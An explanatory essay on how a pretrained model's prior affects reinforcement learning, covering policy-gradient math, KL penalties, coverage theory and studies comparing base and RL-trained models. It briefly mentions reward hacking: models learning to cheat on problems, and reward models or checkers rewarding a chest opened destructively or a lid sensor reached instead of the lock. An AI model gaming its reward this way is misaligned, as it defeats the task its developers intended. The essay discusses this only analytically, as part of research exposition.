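# What a learner's prior contributes to reinforcement learning

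## What a learner brings to its first reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A learner acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the result. An algorithm then adjusts the learner to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL became well known through its success in games such as backgammon and Go. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it has also been a standard stage in training chat assistants and, more recently, language models that solve mathematics problems and write software.

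A learner has to do something worth rewarding before reward can strengthen anything, and what it does at the start depends on what it already is. Its prior is everything that shapes its behaviour and generalisation before the first reward arrives. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the data.) For decades, learners in most RL experiments had almost no prior, because researchers set their parameters at random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists the starting point among the main differences between older RL and the kind that now trains language models, which starts from a network that already has many abilities. So when such a model learns to solve olympiad problems, or to cheat on them, it is reasonable to ask how much of that behaviour came from the reward.

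### One chest, two tools

In a puzzle simplified from one in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), a learner faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. The learner has turned the key once, and nothing happened. It cannot see that the lock is broken and that only the hammer will open the chest.

The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In each situation s, it assigns a probability to every available action a, written π(a | s). Suppose this learner has long experience of locks that merely jam, so it gives a 95% probability to trying the key again and 5% to using the hammer. The reward is 1 if the chest opens and 0 if it does not. In each turn of the RL loop, the learner observes a chest, samples an action from its policy and receives the reward. The training algorithm then shifts probability towards actions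 that earned more, and the loop repeats with another chest of the same kind. Only the hammer opens these chests, so the learner earns 0.05 per chest on average at first. If training goes well, the probability of using the hammer and the average reward both rise towards 1.

In RL, nobody shows the learner the right answer. It discovers that a hammer works on a broken lock only if it happens to try one, whereas a learner trained by imitation would be given examples of people using hammers on broken locks.

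### From the chest to language models

Language models roughly fit the same scheme. A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the model itself as the policy. In the simplest setting, the model receives a single reward, for the finished answer.

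A conversation can easily exceed 10,000 actions, by one estimate, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the well-known game-playing successes of earlier RL. A random policy would be hopeless, because even a vocabulary of only a thousand words allows 10^30 different ten-word answers, nearly all of them gibberish.

Pretraining deals with this before RL begins. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and many ways of approaching a problem. It does not yet learn to be an assistant. In Lambert's example, a freshly pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because it extends the pattern. Developers therefore usually add a stage of instruction tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. In RL, the base model is the language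 model at the start of RL training, whether or not it has been instruction-tuned.

Most of a learner's training computation may be done before it receives its first reward. DeepSeek's R1, which popularised reasoning through RL in 2025, used about 147,000 processor-hours for RL after a pretraining run of 2.8 million. Lambert puts RL's share at roughly 5% of the total, and that share has grown a great deal in models trained since.

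In RL with verifiable rewards, a program determines the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one or by running tests on its code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies the same idea with tools that check formal proofs about software. Many of these methods have the model attempt each problem several times, then score each attempt against the average for that group of attempts.

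Suppose the chest learner makes eight attempts, one with the hammer and seven with the key. The hammer attempt earns a reward of 1 and the key attempts earn 0, so the average is 1/8. The hammer attempt is 7/8 above the average and each key attempt is 1/8 below it, so training makes the learner more likely to use the hammer and less likely to use the key. If all eight attempts use the key, every reward equals the average of zero, and the attempts provide no training signal.

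A check of this kind needs a right answer, and much of what people want from an assistant has none. No program can test whether a reply to a nervous public speaker was kind. In RL from human feedback, the recipe behind ChatGPT, people instead compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a further network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and its score then serves as the reward. In the standard design the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

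P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

When two answers have equal scores, each should be chosen in half of comparisons. The higher-scored answer should be chosen about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of RL by whether they train against a learned judge or a program.

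Developers also build the learned judge from an existing language model, usually the instruction-tuned one, and alter its output so that it returns a single number instead of a next token. The judge and the learner therefore often start from the same network.

### Where the prior gets in

A prior can affect RL in three places. They are easy to confuse because pretraining influences all three in a language model.

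The starting policy determines what the learner tries. If it picks the hammer 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains at least one hammer attempt about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). If it picks the hammer one time in a thousand, fewer than one group in a hundred contains one, so the algorithm rarely has a hammer attempt to learn from, even though the chest, reward and algorithm are the same. This learner's experience holds it back, since a learner with no history that chose between the two tools by coin toss would find the hammer almost at once. Prior experience becomes an advantage when the task is long, because random choice fails when success takes a thousand correct tokens in a row. This is why Clay and colleagues stress that RL on language models relies on strong prior knowledge and does not have to explore from nothing.

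Suppose the hammer has worked and its probability is rising. The learner may have learned to use the hammer on this chest, to use it on any chest, to switch to the other tool when the usual one fails, or to hit whatever is in the way. The reward doesn't distinguish between these lessons, because all of them fit the successful attempt equally well and the reward was 1 under each. But they would lead to different behaviour at the next obstacle, such as a wall of ice with a torch that will not melt it and a rope lying nearby. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit its experience equally well. Part of this bias comes from the design of the network and the training algorithm, and part from what the network learned to treat as similar during pretraining.

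Inductive bias is separate from the starting policy. Two learners could both choose the hammer with 5% probability at this chest, receive the same rewards and learn different lessons. In the original puzzles, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that their small models tended to learn the broad lesson, switching tools at all nine kinds of obstacle or at none.

The reward signal may also have a prior. Suppose the chest has no sensor on its lid, and a reward model scores each attempt from a written account. Its developers trained it on people's comparisons of attempts at ordinary chests, where the better attempt was the neat one with the key. Nobody compared a smashed lid with a closed one. The hammer's score therefore depends on how the reward model generalises, which depends partly on text in which owners use keys and burglars use hammers. The reward model may well give a low score to the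 attempt that opened the chest. If so, RL would train the learner back towards the useless key, and the training curve would look healthy because the score would be going up.

An automatic check has no such leanings. It tests only whether the chest's lid is open. But people still chose what it tests, and it will pass a learner that opens the chest and crushes what was inside.

### What people disagree about

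Researchers disagree about whether RL can build new abilities or only selects among things the base model could already do, making the good ones more frequent. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the second view in its subtitle, "It's Sparse Policy Selection, Not Capability Learning". Lambert held a version of this view, in which the base model sets most of a finished model's potential and later training draws it out, but now expects it to hold only when the later training is light.

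In the chest example, "selection" seems like the right word because the learner was already reaching for the hammer one time in twenty. But suppose the chest opened only if the learner wedged the key into the lid and then struck it with the hammer. The learner would know both moves but might never have combined them. If reward then made the combination routine, whether it had selected a behavior or built one would depend partly on what counts as new, and a fair amount of the disagreement is about that question.

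Claims about the importance of priors in RL are older than most of the evidence for them. In the essay *The Second Half*, Yao (2025), a researcher who built some of the first language-model agents, divides RL into an algorithm, an environment and priors. Yao says researchers spent decades on the algorithm and treated the rest as fixed. OpenAI then focused on environments, first with a standard collection of games and later with attempts to turn the internet into an environment. This produced agents that could play the video game Dota and control a robotic hand, but it never came close to producing one that could use a computer, and skill in one domain did not carry over to another. Yao identifies language pretraining as the missing piece and concludes that the most important part of RL may be the priors, which can come from a process unrelated to RL.

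Yao's essay also gives the example of a player in a text adventure who can type a command to open a chest, or can first reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that, since none is in sight, one may be locked in the chest. Thoughts don't change anything in the game and there are infinitely many of them, so under classical theory they should make the learner worse. Yao compares them to empty boxes. Someone who picks at random between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars, can expect half a million, but if infinitely many empty boxes are added, the expectation falls to zero. On Yao's account, thinking can still help because pretraining has already taught the learner which thoughts tend to be useful.

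Yao admits to not having fully explained why this works. The historical argument alone cannot show that priors caused the improvement, because models and computing budgets were growing over the same years. Yao's own early game-playing agent started from a pretrained language model but still needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to the next. A prior from text seems to help most on tasks that resemble text.

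In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue instead that relying on human data limits what an agent can achieve, and that future agents should learn mostly from their own interactions with the world. Each has since started a company. Silver's, valued at $5 billion according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, is pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton's aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

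A separate dispute is about whether a model's motives come mainly from pretraining or from reward. Here, a model wants an outcome if it steers towards it across many different situations, whether or not the model is conscious. At the end of its training, the chest learner opens every chest it meets. It may be steering towards open chests or towards a high score by whatever route, or it may be playing a helpful locksmith, a character that appears in many versions in pretraining text. Its behaviour would be the same in each case until it met a situation that separated them, such as a chest whose lid sensor is easier to reach than its lock. People who give pretraining the larger role expect RL to settle on a character already in the text, while those who give reward the larger role expect that enough of it will produce aims that no such character had. The answer may differ from the one about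 abilities, because reward could build new mathematical skill while leaving the model's character much as it was.

Both disputes have a counterpart in neuroscience. Animals also learn from reward, and evolution has shaped a newborn's brain before it receives its first one. Neuroscientists disagree about how much behaviour is innate and how much is learned, and about which signals of good and bad the genes fix in advance. Pain is one of these signals, a negative primary reward, and the taste of food to a hungry animal is a positive one. It is much less clear which inborn signal, if any, underlies an adult's wish to be admired.

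## How the starting policy enters the learning rule

Researchers who disagree about whether reward builds new abilities still agree on the mathematics of how a starting policy affects training. The example of the chest, the key and the hammer is enough to work out much of it.

### Why rare actions spread slowly

A language model computes a number, its logit, for every action open to it. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If θ(a) is the logit of action a, then

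π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b.

Policy gradient methods, which include most RL algorithms for language models, move the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For a single choice, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected update as

change in θ(a) = η × π(a) × [r(a) − r̄],

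where η is the step size, r(a) is the action's reward and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The term in brackets is the action's advantage, the amount by which it beats the average. The starting policy enters through the factor π(a). An action that the learner takes one time in a thousand gets a thousandth of the push that its advantage alone would give it.

Let p be the probability of the hammer, which earns 1, while the key earns 0. The average reward is then p. The hammer's advantage is 1 − p, so its logit rises at the rate p(1 − p). The key has probability 1 − p and advantage −p, so its logit falls at the same rate, and the gap between the two logits widens at 2p(1 − p). Under softmax, a small widening of the gap raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. Multiplying the two gives

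dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²,

where t is the number of updates times the step size.

While p is small, this is roughly 2p². The factor p appears twice because the learner seldom tries the hammer and because softmax turns a given change in logits into a smaller change in probability when an action is rare. For a small starting probability p₀, solving the equation gives an escape time of about 1/(2p₀), which is 5 for p₀ = 0.1 and 500 for p₀ = 0.001. Under the full equation, the times to reach even odds are 6.6 and 506. The learner that starts at 0.001 spends about half of its 506 time units reaching 0.002, so its reward curve would look flat even though training was working.

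With only two actions, the better one always gains probability, but a third action can slow its progress. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A learner that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% gets close to the best policy within 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it needs more than 7,000. The first update then raises the second-best action's logit more than four times as much as the best one's, because the learner tries the second-best action five times as often. Once the learner earns about 0.9 on average, the best action's advantage has shrunk to 0.1, which slows the switch to it.

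Mei and colleagues also prove that the learner's reward eventually approaches the maximum. After t updates (with η = 0.4), it falls short by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. The bound is loose in the chest example, but it again contains the square of a small probability. A second paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), proves that any method that follows this gradient must be sensitive to its starting point, an effect it calls the "softmax gravity well".

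Learning can be much slower in tasks with several steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of situations in which the best action keeps becoming less likely until the learner has made enough progress two links away. These delays compound along the chain.

### What a group of attempts can teach

All of this assumes that the algorithm knows the exact average update. In practice it estimates the update from samples, often in groups. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of N contains at least one success with probability

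1 − (1 − p)^N.

Researchers call the same quantity pass@k when they measure a language model by letting it try a problem k times.

Suppose a run consists of 1,000 groups of eight attempts. At p = 0.005, about 3.9% of groups contain a success, so the run can expect about 39 successful groups at its initial success rate. At p = 0.0001, the expected number is 0.8, and there is a 45% chance that the whole run contains no success, in which case refining the update rule would not help. In the small models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained, a run with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning a rare action, though this number varies with the training recipe.

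Averaged over many runs, the group method follows the same gradient as before, multiplied by 1 − 1/N because the group average includes each attempt's own reward. But a single run at p = 0.0001 gets either no updates or an occasional sudden one.

A group in which every attempt succeeds is as uninformative as one in which every attempt fails. At p = 0.95, every attempt succeeds in about two thirds of groups of eight. Groups are most informative on problems that the base model solves some of the time. At p = 0.5, more than 99% of groups of eight carry a signal.

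A base model's average success rate is a poor guide to whether RL can improve it. A model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts across 1,000 problems may have a 0.5% chance on each, in which case RL can learn from the occasional successes. Or it may always solve five of the problems and never solve the rest. Then every group of attempts at a problem contains only successes or only failures, and training on those problems has no effect.

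### Where a KL penalty leaves the learner

In many RL runs, developers also charge the learner for moving away from its base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the base model's probability of answer y and π(y) is the trained model's, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where the developer chooses β. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

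π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π*), and since a divergence is never negative, the maximum lies where π equals π*.

Suppose a question has one right answer, which earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. If the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, its odds are 1 to 999, and the reward multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, the multiplier is about 148 and the final probability is 13%, so a learner that optimised its objective perfectly would still answer wrongly most of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the final probability is 96%.

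Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The base model corresponds to the prior belief, exp(r/β) to the evidence, and the optimal policy to the revised belief. They argue that this explains why the penalty works. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers, even when the reward is perfect, and a model trained that way tends to become repetitive. With the penalty, equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the base model. If the base model favoured one correct proof over another by nine to one, the optimal policy does too.

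The comparison has limits, some of which Korbak and colleagues state. The network may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly, and the Bayesian view gives little guidance on practical choices such as β. This is a problem for the comparison because β determines how strong the "evidence" is, and it reflects a developer's decision more than anything observed. Developers can also change what counts as the prior. If they train with β = 0.2 until the probability of the right answer reaches 13%, adopt the result as the new reference model and train again the same way, the probability at the optimum rises to 96%, the same as if they had used β = 0.1 from the start.

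The formula also describes the endpoint of training, which a run may never reach. The table below combines the three calculations. The first column of results gives the time to reach even odds using the exact gradient and no penalty. The second gives the number of groups with at least one success, assuming the success rate stays at its starting value.

| Starting probability of the right answer | Time to even odds | Useful groups of eight, in 1,000 | Optimum with β = 0.2 | Optimum with β = 0.1 |
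|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 570 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 54 | 77 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | 506 | 8 | 13% | 96% |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 0.8 | 1.5% | 69% |

In the bottom row, the best policy with β = 0.1 gives the right answer 69% of the time, yet nearly half of runs of this length would contain no successes. Some runs, including those of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, have no KL penalty. This removes the ceiling, but the learner still has to come across a success.

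### How much sampling a weak prior costs

An algorithm might do better by searching for good responses instead of waiting for the model to sample them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much this could help. Their answer depends on coverage, the probability that the base model gives to good responses. They measure coverage by C, the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability over the base model's. A large C means poor coverage. In the example with one right answer, C is about 129 for β = 0.2 and 957 for β = 0.1.

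They count two costs separately, the responses an algorithm draws from the model and the rewards it requests. Their first theorem says that there are tasks on which any algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

min{C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2)},

where d is the number of features the model uses to describe a response. The proof hides one good response among a great many poor ones. The algorithm can search for parameter settings that make the hidden response likely, at a cost that grows exponentially with d, or it can sample from the base model until the response turns up, which takes about C draws.

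SpannerSampling, an algorithm designed by Foster and colleagues, draws many responses but at first requests a reward only when a response's features differ enough from those it has already scored. The number of rewards it needs does not depend on C, and the number of samples grows only polynomially with C. A weak prior therefore requires more computation, but not necessarily more human judgements or laboratory tests. With simpler methods that just sample from the current policy, a weak prior can increase the need for both computation and rewards.

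These results assume that RL trains only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, and that this restricted model can represent the optimal policy. Real training changes the whole network, including the features. The lower bound is also a worst case, so some tasks are this hard, but an ordinary mathematics problem may not be.

Coverage has to come from somewhere, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied how pretraining supplies it. They draw a response y to a prompt x from the pretraining data and ask whether the model makes it at least N times less likely than the data do:

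Cov_N = Pr[π_data(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N].

Despite its name, the measure counts failures of coverage, so a lower value is better. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where a model answers N times and a checker keeps the best answer. For RL, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

Developers usually track pretraining by its average prediction loss, but the model with the best loss may not be the best one from which to start RL. One very badly predicted response can dominate an average of log-probabilities. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 and the model trains on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the event never appears, in which case the best-fitting model gives it probability zero. The KL divergence from the data distribution to the model is then infinite, although the model misses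 only 0.1% of the distribution's probability. Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

The main theorem bounds the failures of coverage that remain after training on n examples. The bound is roughly the model family's complexity divided by n, and part of it shrinks further as N grows. For a simple linear model with d parameters, the bound is about d/n, up to logarithmic factors. It hardly depends on the length of the response, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to that length. The theorem assumes that some model in the family matches the data exactly and that training finds the best fit.

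It also assumes that the data contain good responses often enough. If the data have a 10% chance of giving a correct response, an overall coverage failure of ε can become an error of 10ε on the task. If the chance is 0.1%, the error can reach 1,000ε, because missing just 0.1% of the data could mean missing every correct response.

### Why credit for each step changes the cost

Suppose the chest now has a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each. If the lid opens only when every dial is right, a learner with no prior faces 10 billion combinations. If each dial also clicks when it reaches the correct digit, the learner can solve the dials one at a time, in at most 100 tests.

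A reward is sparse if it credits only full success and dense if it also credits partial progress. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove theorems about this difference for language models. In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is L tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens. The features are fixed, and some setting of the final layer scores each correct next token above every alternative by a margin m when the preceding tokens are correct.

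With sparse reward, a prompt on which the model samples the correct response with probability α takes a number of updates proportional to 1/α, which matches the two-action calculation. To bring the average error over all prompts down to ε, the learner has to deal with the hard prompts too. The cost then depends on the base model's likelihood quantile Q(ε), roughly the probability it gives the correct response on the prompt that only a fraction ε of prompts fall below. Apart from logarithmic factors, the required number of rewards is at most

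[min(1/Q(ε), V^L) + 1/ε] / m².

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. They also show that more pretraining does not easily overcome this limit. With fewer than about 1/(m²ε) labelled examples, there are tasks on which any pretraining method leaves Q(ε) at V^(−L), no better than random guessing. With many more examples than that, ordinary pretraining alone reaches an error of about ε. In either case, sparse-reward RL can do little to reduce the average error without an exponential number of attempts. They call this the base model barrier.

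A reward after each token replaces the exponential term V^L with at most L × V, because the learner can find the first correct token, keep it and move on to the next. A good base model reduces the number of attempts further. It needs to give a reasonable probability only to each next correct token, which is a much weaker requirement than giving one to the whole response. For example, a model that gives the right token a probability of one half at each of 30 steps produces the whole response about once in a billion attempts.

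Foster and colleagues reach a similar saving while rewarding only finished responses. Their multi-step algorithm can return to a partial response and try different continuations. It requires the extra assumption that the optimal policy has a simple form at every token.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrated the barrier with a small synthetic model. Its prompts clustered around 32 centres, and at four of them the base model gave the correct response a probability below one in a trillion. Training with sparse reward for 4,000 steps did not change that probability at any of the four, while step-by-step reward raised their average. They also compared the base and finished versions of Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 500 mathematics problems. The finished version did better overall, but on the hardest problems neither appeared to have any chance. This comparison is weaker evidence because they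 drew 64 answers per problem, and a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering correctly would fail all 64 about 94% of the time.

The step-by-step result relies on a perfect checker that recognises the one correct path. Most proofs and programs have many correct paths, and a learned checker of partial work would add its own prior. The barrier is a worst-case result. If what a learner gains from easy prompts carries over to hard ones, it may get past the barrier without having sampled the hard answers at the start. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

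### Writing a prior as a reward

Prior and reward are less separate than they look. Developers have long given learners extra rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Careless shaping can teach the wrong task, since a learner paid for approaching the chest may walk back and forth. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form. It gives every situation s a potential Φ(s) and pays the learner

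F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. A walk that returns to its starting point earns nothing extra overall, and the best policy stays the same.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proves that this kind of shaping has the same effect as a change in the learner's starting values. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it changes the entry by

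α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is now the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available next.

Two such learners must each pick up a hammer and then use it to open a chest. Both use γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The first starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards, with a potential of 0.5 for holding the hammer and zero elsewhere. The second receives no shaping, but its table starts at 0.5 for every action available while holding the hammer and at zero elsewhere. When the first learner picks up the hammer, it receives a shaping reward of 0.45, so its estimate for that action rises by 0.225. The second receives no reward, but its table values the next situation at 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, so its estimate also rises by 0.225. When each learner then strikes the chest and earns 1, their estimates again change by the same amount.

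Wiewiora shows that they always match if both learners have the same experiences. If each learner's choices also depend only on the differences between its estimates in a situation, the two learners will choose their next action with identical probabilities. Most standard ways of choosing actions depend only on these differences.

The proof is for learners that store a separate value for each situation and action, which no language model does. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for equal effects unrealistically strict. The potential depends only on the situation, so it adds the same amount to every action available there and cannot change the learner's first choice. Both chest learners begin indifferent between the key and the hammer, and prefer the hammer only after picking it up once. This kind of shaping can express a belief that some situations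 are promising, but not a habit of choosing one tool.

The equivalence also means that a shaping reward meant to help can act like a bad starting point. Wiewiora notes that starting values below the true ones can make finding a goal take exponentially long, while optimistic values avoid this in predictable environments. Even an ideal potential may not help by itself. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in tests on a 25-by-25 grid, a learner's ability to exploit such a potential depended on its starting values.

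In language models, the KL penalty provides a more direct translation. Korbak and colleagues rewrite the penalised objective as ordinary RL with the reward

r(y) + β log π₀(y) − β log π(y).

The middle term expresses the prior as a reward. For the answer with a base probability of 0.001, this term is −1.38 when β = 0.2, which outweighs the reward of 1 for being right, but only −0.69 when β = 0.1. Unlike potential-based shaping, this term changes which policy is best.

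For any base model that gives every answer some probability, there is a reward that leads to a given final policy. With β = 0.1, a model that ends up giving the right answer 96% of the time could have started with a probability of 0.001 and received a reward of 1, or started at even odds and received a reward of 0.31. The finished models would be identical on that question. But at their starting success rates, only about 8 of the first model's first thousand groups of eight answers would contain the mix of right and wrong answers needed for learning, compared with about 992 of the second model's.

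## The case that reward selects among behaviours pretraining supplied

People who think RL mainly selects among behaviours learned in pretraining accept that it makes models much better at mathematics and programming. A base model has read an enormous number of worked solutions, and when it attempts a hard problem many times, it sometimes gets it right. RL then makes these occasional successes routine. On this view, a trained model that solves a problem nine times in ten is using a method that the base model already used one time in a hundred.

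Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why reward should only select among existing behaviours in language models, when it did more than that in programs that taught themselves Go. A language model relies on its pretraining to find sensible text at all. An attempt that strays far from what the model would normally write is nearly always nonsense and gets no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar answers.

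If they are right, a base model with enough attempts should solve whatever its RL-trained version can solve.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For mathematics, they compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models. The base models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The problems ranged from school exercises to the AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students. The largest k was between 128 and 1,024. They also compared models on programming and on mathematics with pictures, but the starting models for those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

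With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored higher, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points. The gap closed as the number of attempts grew, and the base models usually moved ahead somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model had not, but failed to solve four that the base model had.

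The result was different for distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's worked answers. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every k. A network of that size can therefore have abilities that its base model lacks and that RL had not given it. But R1 had been trained with RL, so the comparison doesn't show how R1 acquired the abilities it passed on.

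When k is large, a model may reach correct answers by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school exercises with success rates below 5%, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had answered, and for 23 of 25 with the RL-trained model. On AIME problems that were hard to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but the programming results agree, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

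RL also makes a model's answers less varied, which puts it at a disadvantage when it gets many attempts. Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of an RL-trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. With many attempts, it then did slightly better than before but still worse than the base model.

Two of their claims go further than their data. They conclude that all the reasoning of the RL-trained models was already present in the base models, partly because a base model gave high probability to its trained version's answers, but they tested this on only two problems. They also write that base models "consistently surpass" the trained ones at large k, but their comparison of six RL algorithms includes exceptions. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, all six trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at k = 256, against 96.2% for the base model. These scores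 are nearly tied, and there was little room to improve.

The narrowing became clearer with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 on similar but unseen problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Single-attempt accuracy on the unseen problems rose only from 25.1% to 28.3%. The run used just 2,000 training problems, so some of the narrowing may be overfitting, which a larger set might reduce.

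### Counting what training gained and lost

A model's average score can stay the same while it stops solving some problems and starts solving others, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models question by question. They counted a question as solved if at least one attempt passed the check, and allowed up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and at least 1,024 in most other subjects. Of the models in the table below, only OLMo 2 was tested differently, with 256 attempts per question and only on mathematics.

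| RL-trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters (version 2) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 |

For every model, the questions it could no longer solve outnumbered those it had become able to solve. The ProRL result is especially hard to reconcile with the opposing view, because ProRL's developers present the model as evidence that long RL training extends what a model can do.

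Some of these changes must be accidents of sampling. A question that a model solves about once in 8,000 attempts may count as solved in one test and unsolved in the next. But if RL had changed nothing, gains and losses should be about equal. For ProRL, 223 questions changed status. Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 127 losses, far fewer than the actual 175. For Phi-4 and OLMo 2, however, chance could account for the whole difference between losses and gains.

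ProRL's ratio of nearly four losses to one gain also overstates the imbalance. The base model had solved 2,563 questions and failed 841. After RL, the model failed about 7% of the questions it had solved before and solved about 6% of those it had failed, so the ratio mostly reflects the difference in size between the two groups. Many of the questions the base model failed were also factual trivia, which training on reasoning problems was unlikely to teach.

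Selection can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. On one set of puzzles about colouring the points of a network, ProRL's base model succeeded 12% of the time with one attempt and its trained model 96%. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. In a harder version, the trained model solved 88% on the first attempt, while the base model solved almost none and needed 4,096 attempts to reach 90%. Someone without an automatic checker to pick out the correct answers could not use the base model for these puzzles.

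To make the comparison fairer to the base models, Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and accepted answers in other formats, because ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection and had learned the expected format. Most of their starting models had already learned from R1's worked answers, which is a bigger problem for the selection view. The counts show that RL added few questions to those a model could already solve when RL began, but they do not show that plain pretraining had supplied the ability to solve the rest.

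They also trained one base model on the same problems both by imitation of worked solutions and by RL. On one test, the model gained 28 questions and lost 18 with imitation, while it gained 12 and lost 34 with RL. RL still gave better results on a single attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. Imitation provided more information because the training data included complete solutions, but the result shows that the base model could have learned to solve more of these problems than it did through RL.

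### Why RL stays near its starting point

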